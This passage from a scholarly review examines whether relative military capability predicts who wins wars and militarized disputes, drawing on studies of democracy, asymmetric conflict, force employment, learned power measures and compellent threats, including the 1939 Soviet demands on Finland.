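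Desch's other objections are about the cases. The 197 observations come from only 66 countries. Britain, Israel and the United States supply about 56 percent of the observations of highly democratic states, and 75 percent of those states' victories. Other advantages these three countries had could therefore be mistaken for effects of democracy. All three were wealthy, seas separated Britain and the United States from their main enemies, and Israel had richer friends than its neighbors did. Desch also disputes some coding. Reiter and Stam count the 1969–70 War of Attrition and the 1982 Lebanon war as Israeli victories, while most analysts call both draws.

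He then excluded wars that he thought couldn't test the theory, including any in which one side had better than a two-to-one advantage on two of three indicators. That left 21 of 75 wars, of which the more democratic state won 12 and lost 9. In a regression on the fair fights that involved clear democracies, with the miscodings corrected, the effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant. But the coefficient barely changed, from 0.0359 on the full data to 0.0364 on the fair fights, while its standard error more than doubled because the sample had shrunk from 197 observations to 34. The smaller sample is too small to establish whether democracy matters, so the loss of significance doesn't show that it has no effect.

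Leaving out draws is a more serious problem. When Downes restored them as a third outcome in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage, whether or not they had started the war. One of these draws is the American war in Vietnam. Downes found that Lyndon Johnson's senior officials knew in advance that escalation promised a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and wreck his domestic program. A much stronger state therefore entered a war without expecting a clear victory. The dispute continued later that year in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes 2009).

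Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), compared the effects of wealth, democracy and military capability on who wins wars. When they sorted wars into tables, states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win whether or not they were the wealthier or the more democratic side. In their probit models, all three factors raised the chance of winning, and capability had the largest effect, followed by wealth and then democracy. Militarily stronger states also fought shorter wars than wealthy or democratic ones. The result for democracy changed depending on whether Israel was counted as a Western or a non-Western democracy, but they report no such sensitivity for capability.

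Democracies' apparent advantage in war may come partly from public finance. According to Broadstreet's *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, extending the vote had no discernible effect on who won wars. Democracies did much better than autocracies that lacked regular budgets, but only somewhat better than autocracies that had them. This fits Organski and Kugler's use of taxation in measuring power.

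Better terrain data haven't settled the question either. In *Place Over Politics*, Sutton (2018) measured the theater's size, variety of elevation and land cover for all 94 interstate wars from 1816 to 2003. He concluded that the claim about democratic victory is incomplete, and that researchers still need to work out how capability, strategy, regime and terrain combine.

### When the gap is very wide

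If capability decides wars, a side with a very large lead should almost never lose. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tested this on wars between very unequal opponents, including colonial wars and wars against insurgents. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the strong side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's.

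That threshold is lower than it sounds, because multiplying two quantities that tend to rise together roughly squares the advantage. The gap has to be ten to one before halving, which a state reaches with about 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers. Measured by population or soldiers alone, its capability ratio would be 0.76.

The book that followed in 2005 covers about 200 such conflicts. Arreguín-Toft found that the strong side won 71.5 percent of them overall, but its win rate fell steeply over time.

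| Period | Conflicts | Won by the strong side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

He explains these outcomes by how the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's ability to fight, by destroying its army or holding ground against it. An indirect strategy attacks the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or, on the strong side, through deliberate violence against civilians, which he calls barbarism. When both sides choose the same type, the strong side can bring its greater resources to bear and usually wins quickly. When they choose opposite types, as when a conventional army chases guerrillas who avoid battle, the war drags on. This favors the weak side, because the strong side usually has less at stake.

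The strong side won 77 percent of the 151 conflicts in which both sides used the same approach, but only 36 percent of the 22 in which they used opposite approaches. The difference is large, but with only 22 opposite-approach conflicts, the strong side's true success rate in such wars could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 57 percent.

The theory explains only a small share of the weak side's victories in the same data. The weak side won 49 conflicts, and in 35 of those both sides used the same approach. If the weak side had won the 22 opposite-approach conflicts at the same rate as the rest, it would have won about five of them instead of 14. Mismatched strategies therefore account for perhaps nine of the 49 upsets.

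Adrien Schu makes a related objection in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a critical reading note on the book. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side's share of victories still fell from 93 percent in 1800–1849 to 68 percent in 1950–2003, so something other than the match of strategies must have made weak states harder to beat. Schu also points to Arreguín-Toft's own main case. By his account, the United States had beaten the Vietnamese communists militarily by 1969, after it too turned to indirect methods, but still lost the war. The Soviet Union likewise hurt the Afghan resistance badly once it changed its approach, but then withdrew. In both cases the weaker side outlasted a stronger one that was less willing to bear losses, which is Rosen's point about cost tolerance.

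Some of the decline since 1950 may also come from counting only the combatants' own resources and not the aid they received. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the Afghan resistance had American ones. Arreguín-Toft mentions the argument that no war during the Cold War was truly unequal because of superpower support.

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) emphasizes the strong side's aims. Force alone can achieve some of them, such as seizing territory or driving an army out of it. Others require the target's consent, as when a government has to change its policy or a population has to accept a new regime. A strong state can estimate fairly well what it will take to destroy an army, but it is much less able to predict how much punishment the enemy will endure before consenting. It is therefore more likely to start a war of the second kind and later find that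 winning would require more than it is willing to sacrifice.

According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, Sullivan analyzed all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary. Her model includes the war aim, whether the target was a state or an armed group, and whether each side had an ally. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 percent chance in the 1991 Gulf War, where the aim was to expel Iraq's army from Kuwait. It was right in 80 percent of the conflicts.

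The Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarizes her follow-up article from 2008. Major powers' interventions for aims that force could secure lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Interventions that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main aim. The same few powers, all much stronger than their enemies, carried out both kinds of intervention, so differences in capability probably don't explain the gap. Harder political situations might explain part of it, since a government that could simply take what it wanted would presumably do so.

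*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro 2025) finds that military spending has a very small effect on victory. The study covers conflicts since 1948 with at least 25 battle deaths a year, largely civil wars, and identifies winners in the roughly 30 percent that had a clear victor. A 12 percent increase in a country's military spending was associated with a 0.52 percent increase in its probability of winning. At that rate, doubling the budget would raise that probability by about 3 percent. The same 12 percent increase was associated with 3.4 percent fewer casualties on the country's own side and 1.8 percent more battle deaths overall, so spending seems to affect casualties more than victory. The estimate for victory may be too low, because governments also raise spending when a war is going badly.

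### Numbers, technology and skill in battle

National totals include much that never reaches the front. Studies of battles come closer to measuring the forces that fought, and they also provide the most direct evidence on technology.

The best-known rule about numbers is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. That is three-quarters of the combined strength, or a ratio of 0.75, but the rule applies to the forces at the point of attack, not to the two countries as a whole. Suppose two armies have 30 divisions each along a front of ten equal sectors, and the defender puts three in every sector. The attacker can mass nine divisions in one sector, which gives it a three-to-one advantage there, and still have 21 to hold the other nine sectors. So even if the rule were true, we could infer little from it about the national ratio a state needs.

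The evidence for the rule is poor in any case. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Stephen Biddle reviewed the field in *Military Power* (2004) and noted that nobody had found empirical support for the rule. He said the same of Lanchester's equations, a mathematical theory of attrition from the First World War that many combat models still use. In the best-known version, an army's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the *square* of the number of weapons. An army with half as many tanks as its opponent would need tanks four times as effective to match it. If real battles followed this formula, numbers would matter much more than technology.

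Biddle's own theory is about force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1918 artillery and machine guns could destroy any force that moved in the open. The armies that coped learned to disperse, use cover, suppress the enemy with supporting fire and advance in small groups that could act on their own. Defenders learned to hold their positions in depth and keep reserves. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. It is hard to learn because it requires good junior leaders and a lot of training, and many armies have never mastered it.

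In this theory, the value of a technological edge depends on how well the enemy hides, so better weapons widen the gap in losses between armies that can hide and armies that can't. Suppose a new gunsight raises the share of exposed vehicles that gunners destroy from 20 to 60 percent, but the share of well-hidden ones only from 5 to 10 percent. With the new sight, gunners would destroy 40 more vehicles if a careless enemy left 100 exposed, but only five more if a skilled enemy hid all 100.

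The 1991 Gulf War is Biddle's main example. Coalition losses were extraordinarily low, and many observers credited precision weapons and thermal sights. Biddle varied the conditions in computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply when he removed the technological advantages, and also when the Iraqis kept the same equipment but corrected mistakes such as badly prepared positions. The low losses required both the American technology and the Iraqi errors. One simulated battle is thin support for a general theory, but it is a good reason not to treat the war as a pure test of technology.

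The fall of France supports the same conclusion without relying on a simulation. By Desch's figures, Germany in 1940 had about 0.8 times the steel production of Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, 0.9 times their military manpower and 0.8 times their population. It beat them in six weeks. Most historians don't think German tanks were better than French ones, and they look for the explanation in how the German army concentrated its tanks and how slowly the French command reacted.

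Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the theory statistically in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012) by coding how far armies had used the modern system. They found evidence that using it affects who wins. Coding is the hard part of any such test, because a historian who knows that an army collapsed will more easily notice that its positions were shallow and its reserves late. Skill is also difficult to judge in advance. As the Dupuy Institute notes, Biddle conceded that past forecasts based on force employment also had a poor record.

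Michael Beckley's 2010 article on economic development and military effectiveness studied 381 battles fought since 1900. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Measuring Military Might* (2010), income per person was the best single predictor of which side won, while defense budgets, troop numbers and stocks of equipment predicted the winner no better than chance. With income per person held fixed, democracy appeared to weaken armies, the reverse of Reiter and Stam's finding.

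Beckley reasons that developed countries have better technology, better infrastructure and better-educated soldiers. His result is therefore encouraging for a state with a technological lead, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of that lead from the effects of the schooling and organization that usually come with it. A rich country's army has both advanced radar and people who can maintain it. Oil-rich countries would be a better test, since they can buy the radar without having the trained people. The 381 battles also come from far fewer wars, so a few skilled armies, such as Germany's or Israel's, may appear many times.

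Richard Saunders and Mark Souva studied a narrower advantage in *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) and found that the side with air superiority was more likely to win battles. Of the studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that a specific, technology-heavy advantage helps a side win. An army that the enemy can watch and bomb from above has trouble moving, supplying itself or massing for an attack.

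But air superiority is partly a result of skill. In June 1967, according to Desch, Israel's national product was $3.6 billion and its Arab opponents' was $16.1 billion, which gives Israel a ratio of 0.18. Israeli pilots destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in the first morning. They had good French aircraft, but Egypt had modern Soviet ones. The surprise depended on planning, intelligence and very fast turnaround between sorties, so a variable for Israeli air superiority in the later land battles partly reflects those skills.

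### What remains of the capability effect

Henderson and Bayer found that capability was the strongest predictor of victory in wars, while Beckley found that material resources did not predict victory in battles. Both can be right, because turning industry and population into forces at the front takes longer than a battle lasts. Germany won in France in 1940, but the alliance it faced in Europe from 1941 had 3.8 times the Axis's steel production and 2.5 times its population, and could replace its own lost armies.

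The estimated effect of capability also depends on which controls a researcher includes. Skill and strategy are partly products of resources, since a rich state can afford more flying hours, larger exercises and longer schooling for its officers. If doubling a budget raises the chance of victory by 20 percentage points, 12 of them through better training, a regression that holds training fixed will estimate the budget's effect at only 8 points. That is the right number for comparing two equally trained armies, but it is too low for a government deciding whether to double its budget. Reiter and Stam find a large capability effect even with strategy held fixed, so their estimate may understate the total effect of resources.

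Controls chosen after a war can rely on information that forecasters may not have had before it, such as which strategy each side would use. In 1965 nobody could confidently code Vietnam as "opposite approach", and in May 1940 the French high command did not know that its own reserves would be late. The 52 percent reduction in loss measures how well capability, terrain and strategy together fit past wars. A government forecasting its next war has the capability figures and the map, but has to guess at much of the rest.

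War aims are an exception, because the stronger side chooses them and can usually tell before the war whether achieving them requires the enemy's consent.

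## Predicting how militarized disputes end

Measured capability predicts how militarized disputes end much less well than it predicts who wins wars. Few disputes become wars. The Correlates of War Project lists roughly 2,500 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2010, and fewer than a hundred wars between states over about the same period. Most disputes end long before either side has used its full strength. A government that wants leverage from its power will mostly have to get it in these disputes.

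### Capability against resolve

Zeev Maoz's *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes* (1983) compares two explanations of who prevails in a dispute. In the capability model, the side with more resources prevails because its opponent expects to lose a war. In the resolve model, the side prepared to suffer and risk more prevails, whatever its resources. Maoz tested both on a random sample of 164 disputes and found that capabilities were unrelated to outcomes and that resolve explained them better.

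The Cod Wars show how a much weaker state can win a dispute. Between 1958 and 1976, Iceland extended its fishing limits three times. British warships escorted trawlers into the disputed waters, Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets, ships rammed each other, and each time Britain eventually gave way. Britain had about 250 times Iceland's population and one of the world's largest navies, while Iceland had no army. Britain could have sunk the patrol boats, but no British government thought the fishing was worth that much force. Iceland earned most of its export income from fish, and it could threaten to close a NATO base.

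Nobody has measured how much each government cared about each issue since 1816, so a study on this scale has to infer resolve from conduct, such as which state moved first and how far each side escalated. A state decides whether to move first before anyone knows the result, but how far it escalates depends partly on how the dispute is going. If a government backs down in the first week, the record will show little escalation, a coder may read that as low resolve, and low resolve will then seem to predict the retreat. Maoz's evidence for resolve is weaker to the extent that it relies on clues like escalation. His evidence on capability doesn't have this problem, because the figures on soldiers and steel describe states before their disputes ended.

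The finding on capability has a different limitation, its sample size. Suppose half of the 164 disputes had a clear winner, and the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning such a dispute. A sample of 82 would then fail to show a statistically significant advantage more than half the time. Maoz's result is good evidence against a large effect of capability, but he could easily have missed a modest one.

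### A better measure from the same figures

Capability may hardly matter in disputes, or the usual index, CINC, may measure it badly. To test the second possibility, Carroll and Kenkel kept the data behind CINC but replaced its formula with one derived from past disputes by machine learning.

The sources listed in Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* include two datasets from the Correlates of War Project. One records the disputes, and the other gives each state's annual figures for the six components of CINC. Each dispute between states A and B therefore has an outcome (A prevails, B prevails, or stalemate) and twelve numbers, six for each state.

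Many of those numbers are missing, so the first step was multiple imputation. A statistical model estimates each missing figure several times from the existing data, with some random variation. If a country's military budget is missing for one year, the first completed copy of the data might put it at 40 million, the second at 55 million and the third at 47 million. The copies nearly agree where other evidence allows a precise estimate. Where they disagree, the predictions based on them also differ, which reflects the uncertainty about the missing figures.

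Carroll and Kenkel then trained an ensemble on the completed data, with each component of CINC as a separate predictor. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several methods, such as a regression and a decision tree. A decision tree sorts disputes using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether A has more than 200,000 soldiers and, if so, whether B outspends A. If three methods estimate A's chance of prevailing at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15, and the ensemble weights them at 50, 30 and 20 percent, the combined forecast is 0.155.

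Methods this flexible can fit the disputes they are trained on closely yet predict new ones poorly, so researchers judge them by cross-validation. They divide the disputes into, say, ten groups, fit a method to nine and use it to predict the tenth. They repeat this for each group, so every prediction comes from a model fitted without that dispute. The methods that predict best get the largest weights in the ensemble.

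Cross-validation guards well against memorizing, but it is an easier test than forecasting. Because the groups are drawn at random, a model may predict a dispute from 1935 using disputes from 1995. Random grouping also splits the disputes of long-standing rivals across groups. India and Pakistan have had dozens, and a model can do well on those left out of its training by learning from the others how that pair usually behaves.

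Once trained, the ensemble can forecast the outcome of a dispute between any two states in any year, even if they have never had one. These forecasts are the DOE scores. *The Balance of Power and War* describes them as the probability that A would win if A and B fought. This is a simplification, because many of the underlying disputes involved no fighting and stalemate is also a possible outcome.

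In Carroll and Kenkel's test, DOE scores improved on the baseline about ten times as much as the capability ratio did. The multiple is large mainly because the ratio's improvement was very small, so disputes may still be hard to predict. If the ratio removed 2 percent of the baseline's error, for instance, DOE scores would remove about 20 percent.

### Why the ratio does so badly

A large share of disputes end in stalemate, and this alone can make a decent predictor of winners look almost useless. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 80 end in stalemate, A prevails in 10 and B in 10. The table shows how much different kinds of knowledge would reduce log loss.

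| What the forecaster knows | Log loss | Proportional reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only how common each outcome is | 0.639 | 0% |
| Also which side is stronger, if the stronger side wins 70% of decided disputes | 0.623 | 3% |
| The same, if the stronger side wins 80% | 0.600 | 6% |
| Which side would win any decided dispute, but not which disputes will be decided | 0.500 | 22% |
| Which disputes will be decided, but not who will win them | 0.139 | 78% |

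So even if the stronger side won 70 percent of decided disputes, about as often as it wins wars, knowing which side was stronger would remove only 3 percent of the loss. The capability ratio's poor score is therefore compatible with the fairly high hit rates in tallies of wars, which usually leave out draws. Most of the possible gain comes from knowing whether either side will win. The ratio may help a little with that, since a very lopsided dispute may be more likely to have a winner, but it mainly describes which side is stronger.

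Whether a dispute ends decisively probably depends on what the two states can do to each other, and the ratio discards much of that information. A pair with CINC scores of 0.20 and 0.05 has a ratio of 0.8, and so does a pair with 0.0004 and 0.0001. Both states in the first pair are substantial powers, while in the second, possibly neither could send a battalion to the other's capital. A model given all twelve figures can distinguish these pairs.

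It can also learn weights from the outcomes, whereas CINC gives every component a weight of one sixth, and it can let the value of one component depend on another. A million soldiers add more to the strength of a state that can equip and transport them, but a weighted sum adds the same amount for each extra soldier in every state. A decision tree can first split states by energy consumption and then treat large armies differently in industrial and agrarian states.

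How well the components indicate military strength also changes over time. Steel output in 1910 was a fair guide to how many warships and heavy guns a country could build. In 2010 China made about eight times as much steel as the United States, but its navy was not eight times as strong. CINC gives steel the same weight in both years. A flexible model can account for some of the change even without the date as an input, because world production grew so much that the raw tonnage indicates the period.

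### DOE scores as a control variable

Most studies that include the capability ratio use it to control for differences in strength while examining another question, such as whether democracies fight less. Carroll and Kenkel re-ran 18 published analyses of this kind with DOE scores in place of the standard measure. The replacement usually improved the fit, both on the original cases and out of sample. In a separate replication, using DOE scores overturned an earlier study's conclusion about when conflict is most likely.

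The studies that Kenkel and Carroll list cover subjects including whether capitalism promotes peace, when armies obey the laws of war, whether refugees cause conflict between states, and how countries that share a river negotiate treaties. This range makes the general improvement more impressive, but it also raises doubt about what DOE scores measure. If a score built to predict the outcomes of military disputes helps explain river treaties, the reason may be that military strength matters in those negotiations, or that the score also reflects wealth, size or historical period.

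Souva later compared DOE scores with his own weapons-based measure, MMP, by using each as a control variable. Models with DOE scores fitted better in 12 cases, worse in 6 and about equally well in 6. If the two measures were equally good, a split of 12 to 6 or wider among the untied cases would occur about 24 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that DOE is better. MMP also did reasonably well for a measure that uses only weapons data and was not fitted to dispute outcomes.

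### What a learned measure can explain

DOE scores are fitted to the outcomes of disputes, which limits how researchers can use them to explain those outcomes. If a researcher regresses dispute outcomes on DOE scores, finding a strong relationship adds nothing, because the scores were fitted to produce it. Cross-validation shows that the pattern holds in disputes that weren't used to fit the model, but it doesn't show why. Rich states might prevail because they have better weapons, or because they pick disputes over matters their opponents care little about. The twelve figures would show the same pattern in either case.

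Using the scores to study something else, such as when disputes begin, avoids this circularity, but the scores may be a flawed proxy for strength. Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022), in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies*, reviewed 48 articles from three leading political science journals that used machine learning or other computational methods. More than two thirds of them estimated a proxy for something nobody can observe directly. Such a proxy may miss part of the concept, contain random noise, or absorb other factors. DOE scores are probably vulnerable to all three. They leave out allies and geography, which the components of CINC don't cover. They also vary with the imputed figures and may reflect wealth as well as strength.

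These errors can bias both the estimated effect in a later regression and its standard error. Knox and colleagues show that in many common research settings, analysts can still establish whether an effect exists and its direction. Its size is much harder to estimate without strong assumptions about the errors.

Carroll has since measured part of this problem in a project on civil wars, *Fighting in the Shadow of Intervention* (2026). Its proxy estimates how much outside intervention each side in a possible civil war could expect. Carroll trained nine prediction methods on data about 190 civil wars that began between 1946 and 2014, with DOE scores among roughly 105 inputs. Their ensemble reduced the loss on unseen cases by 47 percent, which is very good for this field.

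Carroll then used the proxy in an ordinary regression to test whether expected intervention affects the start of civil wars. Expected help for the government had a coefficient of −1.62, which suggests that it deters rebels. If we treat the proxy as exact, the standard error is about 0.39 and the coefficient is more than four standard errors from zero. To account for uncertainty in the proxy, he repeated the analysis with 25 versions of it, resampling the cases 200 times for each. The standard error rose to 1.37 and the 95 percent interval ran from −4.63 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For expected help to the opposition, the standard error was 2.9 times as large as when the proxy was treated as exact.

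About 92 percent of the uncertainty in the first coefficient came from constructing the proxy. The figure for DOE scores could be much lower, because interventions in civil wars are rarer than disputes and the civil war proxy adds up forecasts for many possible interveners. Even so, a regression that treats DOE scores as exact data will understate the uncertainty in its estimate of power's effect. This matters less for the 18 replications, which compared how well the measures fit.

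### Inferring strength from results

A researcher can also ignore soldiers and steel altogether and infer strength from who beat whom. Sports statisticians do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor an ability and sets

P(A beats B) = ability of A / (ability of A + ability of B)

The formula has the same form as the capability ratio, but the abilities are estimated from the results. If A has won three of its four contests with B, its ability is three times B's. If B has won two of three against C, its ability is twice C's. A should then have six times C's ability and beat it with probability 6/7, or 0.86, even though the two have never met. With more contests, the results won't all imply the same abilities, so a computer finds the abilities that make the full set of results most probable.

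The basic Bradley-Terry model is hard to apply to states. Many have had only one or two disputes with a clear winner, and a state that has won its only contest gets an infinite ability estimate. States also change too much over time for Germany in 1870 and Germany in 1990 to share a rating, and the model does not allow for draws. Researchers can address the shortage of contests by calculating ability from characteristics such as wealth or democracy, so that every state's results help to estimate the same few coefficients. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package, covers this version and a "home advantage" term, which raises one side's odds regardless of ability. In a study of conflict, the home side can be the state that moved first.

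Renshon and Spirling (2015), in *Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations*, applied the model to wars and lower-level disputes. Moving first gave states a substantial advantage in lower-level disputes but little in wars. Democracy helped states in some contexts and impaired their fighting ability in others, so the results only partly support the claim that democracies are better at winning.

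The finding for wars seems to conflict with the old observation that states that start wars usually win them. thirdwave's data suggest how both can be right. Initiators with greater net resources than their targets won about twice as often as those with fewer. A model with one term for greater resources and one for moving first fits these data if greater resources multiply the odds of winning by 2.7 and moving first multiplies them by 1.8. An initiator exactly as strong as its target would then win 64 percent of the time. But this model controls for ability only crudely, by which side has more resources. Governments also know things about their armies that GDP doesn't reflect, and they attack when those things are in their favor. A model that measured ability more completely would therefore attribute less of the initiators' success to moving first.

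Moving first helps more in disputes than in wars, and one reason may be that a government starting a dispute can choose an issue it cares about and take something small enough that the target won't fight to get it back. In a war, the target has already decided to fight and has time to mobilize. Part of the effect could also come from how disputes enter the data. When a coast guard seizes a foreign trawler, the seizure both opens the dispute and achieves its purpose. The advantage of moving first is at least consistent with Maoz's emphasis on resolve, if the state that moves first usually cares more about the issue.

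### Errors in the record of disputes

All of these studies depend on judgments about how each dispute ended. The Correlates of War coders choose among several outcomes, including victory, yielding, compromise, stalemate and the release of a seized ship or crew. A researcher who needs three outcomes has to combine some of these, and may group compromise with stalemate, for instance, even though one side may have gained a good deal from the compromise.

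Stalemate is a difficult category too, because it often means that the state defending the status quo got what it wanted. In 1958 China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, which Taiwan held with American support. The crisis faded and Taiwan kept the islands, so what looked like a stalemate was a success for Taiwan and the United States. If strong states often use their power to keep what they have, a count of victories will leave out much of what that power achieves.

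Other errors are plain mistakes. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little checked the dispute records from 1816 onward against the Correlates of War Project's own coding rules and changed more than 72 percent of the data. They recommend dropping 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total. For some of these they found no militarized incident, others were part of a dispute already in the data, and for 19 they found no source that supported the original entry. They made major changes to another 34 percent, including corrections to outcomes, dates, deaths and participants. The remaining changes are minor.

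Miscoded outcomes can make predictions look much worse. Suppose the stronger side really wins 80 percent of decided disputes, but coders name the wrong winner in a random tenth of them. The stronger side will then appear to win 74 percent, and knowing which side is stronger will reduce log loss in these disputes by at most 17 percent, rather than 28 percent. Errors in the recorded outcomes may therefore explain some of the capability ratio's poor performance.

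Converting disputes into yearly data removes more information. France and Italy began three separate disputes in 1860, but a dataset with one row per pair and year can include only one. Gibler and colleagues keep the dispute with the most deaths, breaking ties by hostility level, then length, then date. This rule is sensible for studying when conflict breaks out, but it could greatly affect a study of outcomes because it discards minor disputes, which may end differently.

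The DOE scores draw partly on the Correlates of War Project's own dispute data, not the corrected version. Random errors in that data should make both the DOE scores and the capability ratio look like worse predictors than they are. Systematic errors could favor DOE. If coders more often identified a winner in disputes between industrial countries, because newspapers and archives covered those disputes better, a flexible model could pick up an association between high energy consumption and decisive outcomes. The model would then predict the coded outcomes well, even in cross-validation, without capturing any effect of power.

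## Whether stronger states win concessions by threat

Of all the evidence on relative power, the dataset in Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) comes closest to recording attempts to turn strength into concessions. In it, the stronger side gets its way less often than the weaker side. The dataset covers cases in which one government made a demand and threatened force to get it. Most militarized disputes provide no evidence on whether threats work because neither side demands anything, as when a border patrol fires across a river or a jet strays into foreign airspace. Only 124 of the 1,881 militarized disputes in those years, or 6.6 percent, match one of Sechser's cases.

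### What counts as a threat and as compliance

An episode enters the dataset if one state, the challenger, explicitly demands that another, the target, change something material, and threatens force if the target refuses. The threat can be a verbal warning or a military maneuver that accompanies the demand. The challenger needn't set a deadline. Bluffs count too, since the target can't be sure at the time that the challenger is bluffing.

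Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and warnings not to do something. In 1950, for example, Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross into North Korea. American troops hadn't yet crossed, so the warning was an attempt to deter. The same rule excludes cases where a state takes what it wants and then warns the owner to accept the loss, because the owner could comply by doing nothing.

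The dataset contains 210 episodes. Sechser scores the target's response as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance, and separately records whether a challenger that used force eventually achieved its aims. The demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 therefore counts as a failed threat followed by a military success.

Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 percent. That figure includes both targets that gave in at once and those that gave in after some fighting, though the data record whether the challenger used force and whether the target lost 100 or more people. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of such threats at 35 percent, and a stricter limit on how much force a success can involve would lower Sechser's figure too. Deterrent threats seem to work more often. Sechser cites two studies that found success rates of 50 and 59 percent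 when states threatened force to protect an ally or client.

Some threats came from several states at once, so the 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had the higher CINC score in 67.6 percent of these pairs. Major powers threatened minor powers in 114 pairs, and minor powers threatened major powers in 16. Military spending, which Sechser used to compare success rates, was even more lopsided.

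| Challenger's military spending | Episodes | Full compliance | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher than the target's | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Lower than the target's | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |

If spending made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. This assumes the episodes are independent, which they aren't. Japan made 28 of the threats, many of them against China in the 1930s, and the crises over German reparations after the First World War appear as several separate episodes. The true uncertainty is therefore larger. Even allowing generously for this, there is no sign that the bigger spender had an advantage. Nuclear-armed challengers also did badly against targets without nuclear weapons.

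### Goliath's curse

In the bargaining model, a challenger that knows how much the target will concede never demands more, however strong it is. Explaining Sechser's table therefore requires a reason why strong challengers overreach more often than weak ones.

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that giving in easily to a threat makes a state look soft and may invite another challenge, so the target stands to lose more than what it hands over. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, and the target would accept. In his account, military strength makes a challenger more likely to underestimate this loss and offer too little compensation. He supports the argument with a formal model and a historical example, not a regression.

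Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, explains the fear with a two-round model. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war against B over a prize worth 1. A doesn't know whether B is tough, with a war cost of 0.05, or weak, with a war cost of 0.20. If there is only one dispute, a tough B accepts any demand up to 0.55 and a weak B any demand up to 0.70.

Now suppose a second dispute may follow, and that its prize is worth 0.8 today. If a weak B accepts a demand that a tough B would have refused, A learns that B is weak and will demand 0.70 next time. If B fights, A believes B is tough and will demand only 0.55. Those better terms are worth 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12, to B today, so a weak B now refuses any demand above 0.58, even if it must fight a war it would rather avoid to appear tough.

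In the chapter, A knows all this and lowers its demand. The curse in the 2010 article arises when A doesn't know it. If A plans no further demands and assumes that B knows this, A will demand 0.70 and end up at war with a state that would have conceded 0.58. The mistake grows with A's strength. If A could inflict twice as much damage on either type of B, it should lower its demand by 0.24 instead of 0.12.

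The chapter adds a reason why a strong challenger might fail more often even without misjudging anything. A can always make a modest demand that both types accept, or gamble on a larger one that a tough B will refuse. The gamble pays if the probability that B is tough is below

(weak B's cost − tough B's cost) / (A's cost + weak B's cost)

With A's cost at 0.30, this threshold is 0.15 / 0.50, or 0.30. If A becomes stronger, halving its own cost and doubling B's costs, the threshold rises to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55. A will now gamble even when war is slightly more likely than not. Sechser assumes that every probability of facing a tough target is equally likely initially, so the chance that a threat fails is half the square of the threshold. That chance rises from 4.5 percent to 15 percent. A is still better off being stronger, because it gains more when its larger demands succeed and loses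 less when they fail.

The model correctly predicts the direction of the difference in Sechser's table but not its size. Under its assumptions, the failure rate can't exceed 50 percent, even for a challenger that would suffer no losses by fighting, yet challengers with the larger budget failed 64 percent of the time. Some of those failures may have been partial concessions. If not, something besides calculated gambling must explain the failures above 50 percent, and the misjudgment described in the 2010 article is one candidate.

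Finland in 1939 is Sechser's main example. Stalin wanted more room to defend Leningrad, which lay about 20 miles from the Finnish border. He asked for part of the Karelian isthmus, islands in the Gulf of Finland, anchorage rights and a naval base at Hanko. The Soviet Union had more than forty times Finland's population, and Stalin believed he could easily win a war. His negotiators tried for months to find the Finns' limit, at one point gesturing at a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate.

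Stalin moderated some of his demands but passed up several Finnish counteroffers, and he invaded Finland on November 30. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in a little over three months. Finland then ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded.

The Finns had good reason to doubt that one concession would be the last. Czechoslovakia had given up its border districts to Germany in 1938 and lost its independence within six months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Moscow also wanted Finland to dismantle its fortifications on the isthmus, which would have left it less able to resist the next demand. Finland's refusal can therefore be explained without assuming that it worried about its reputation for toughness.

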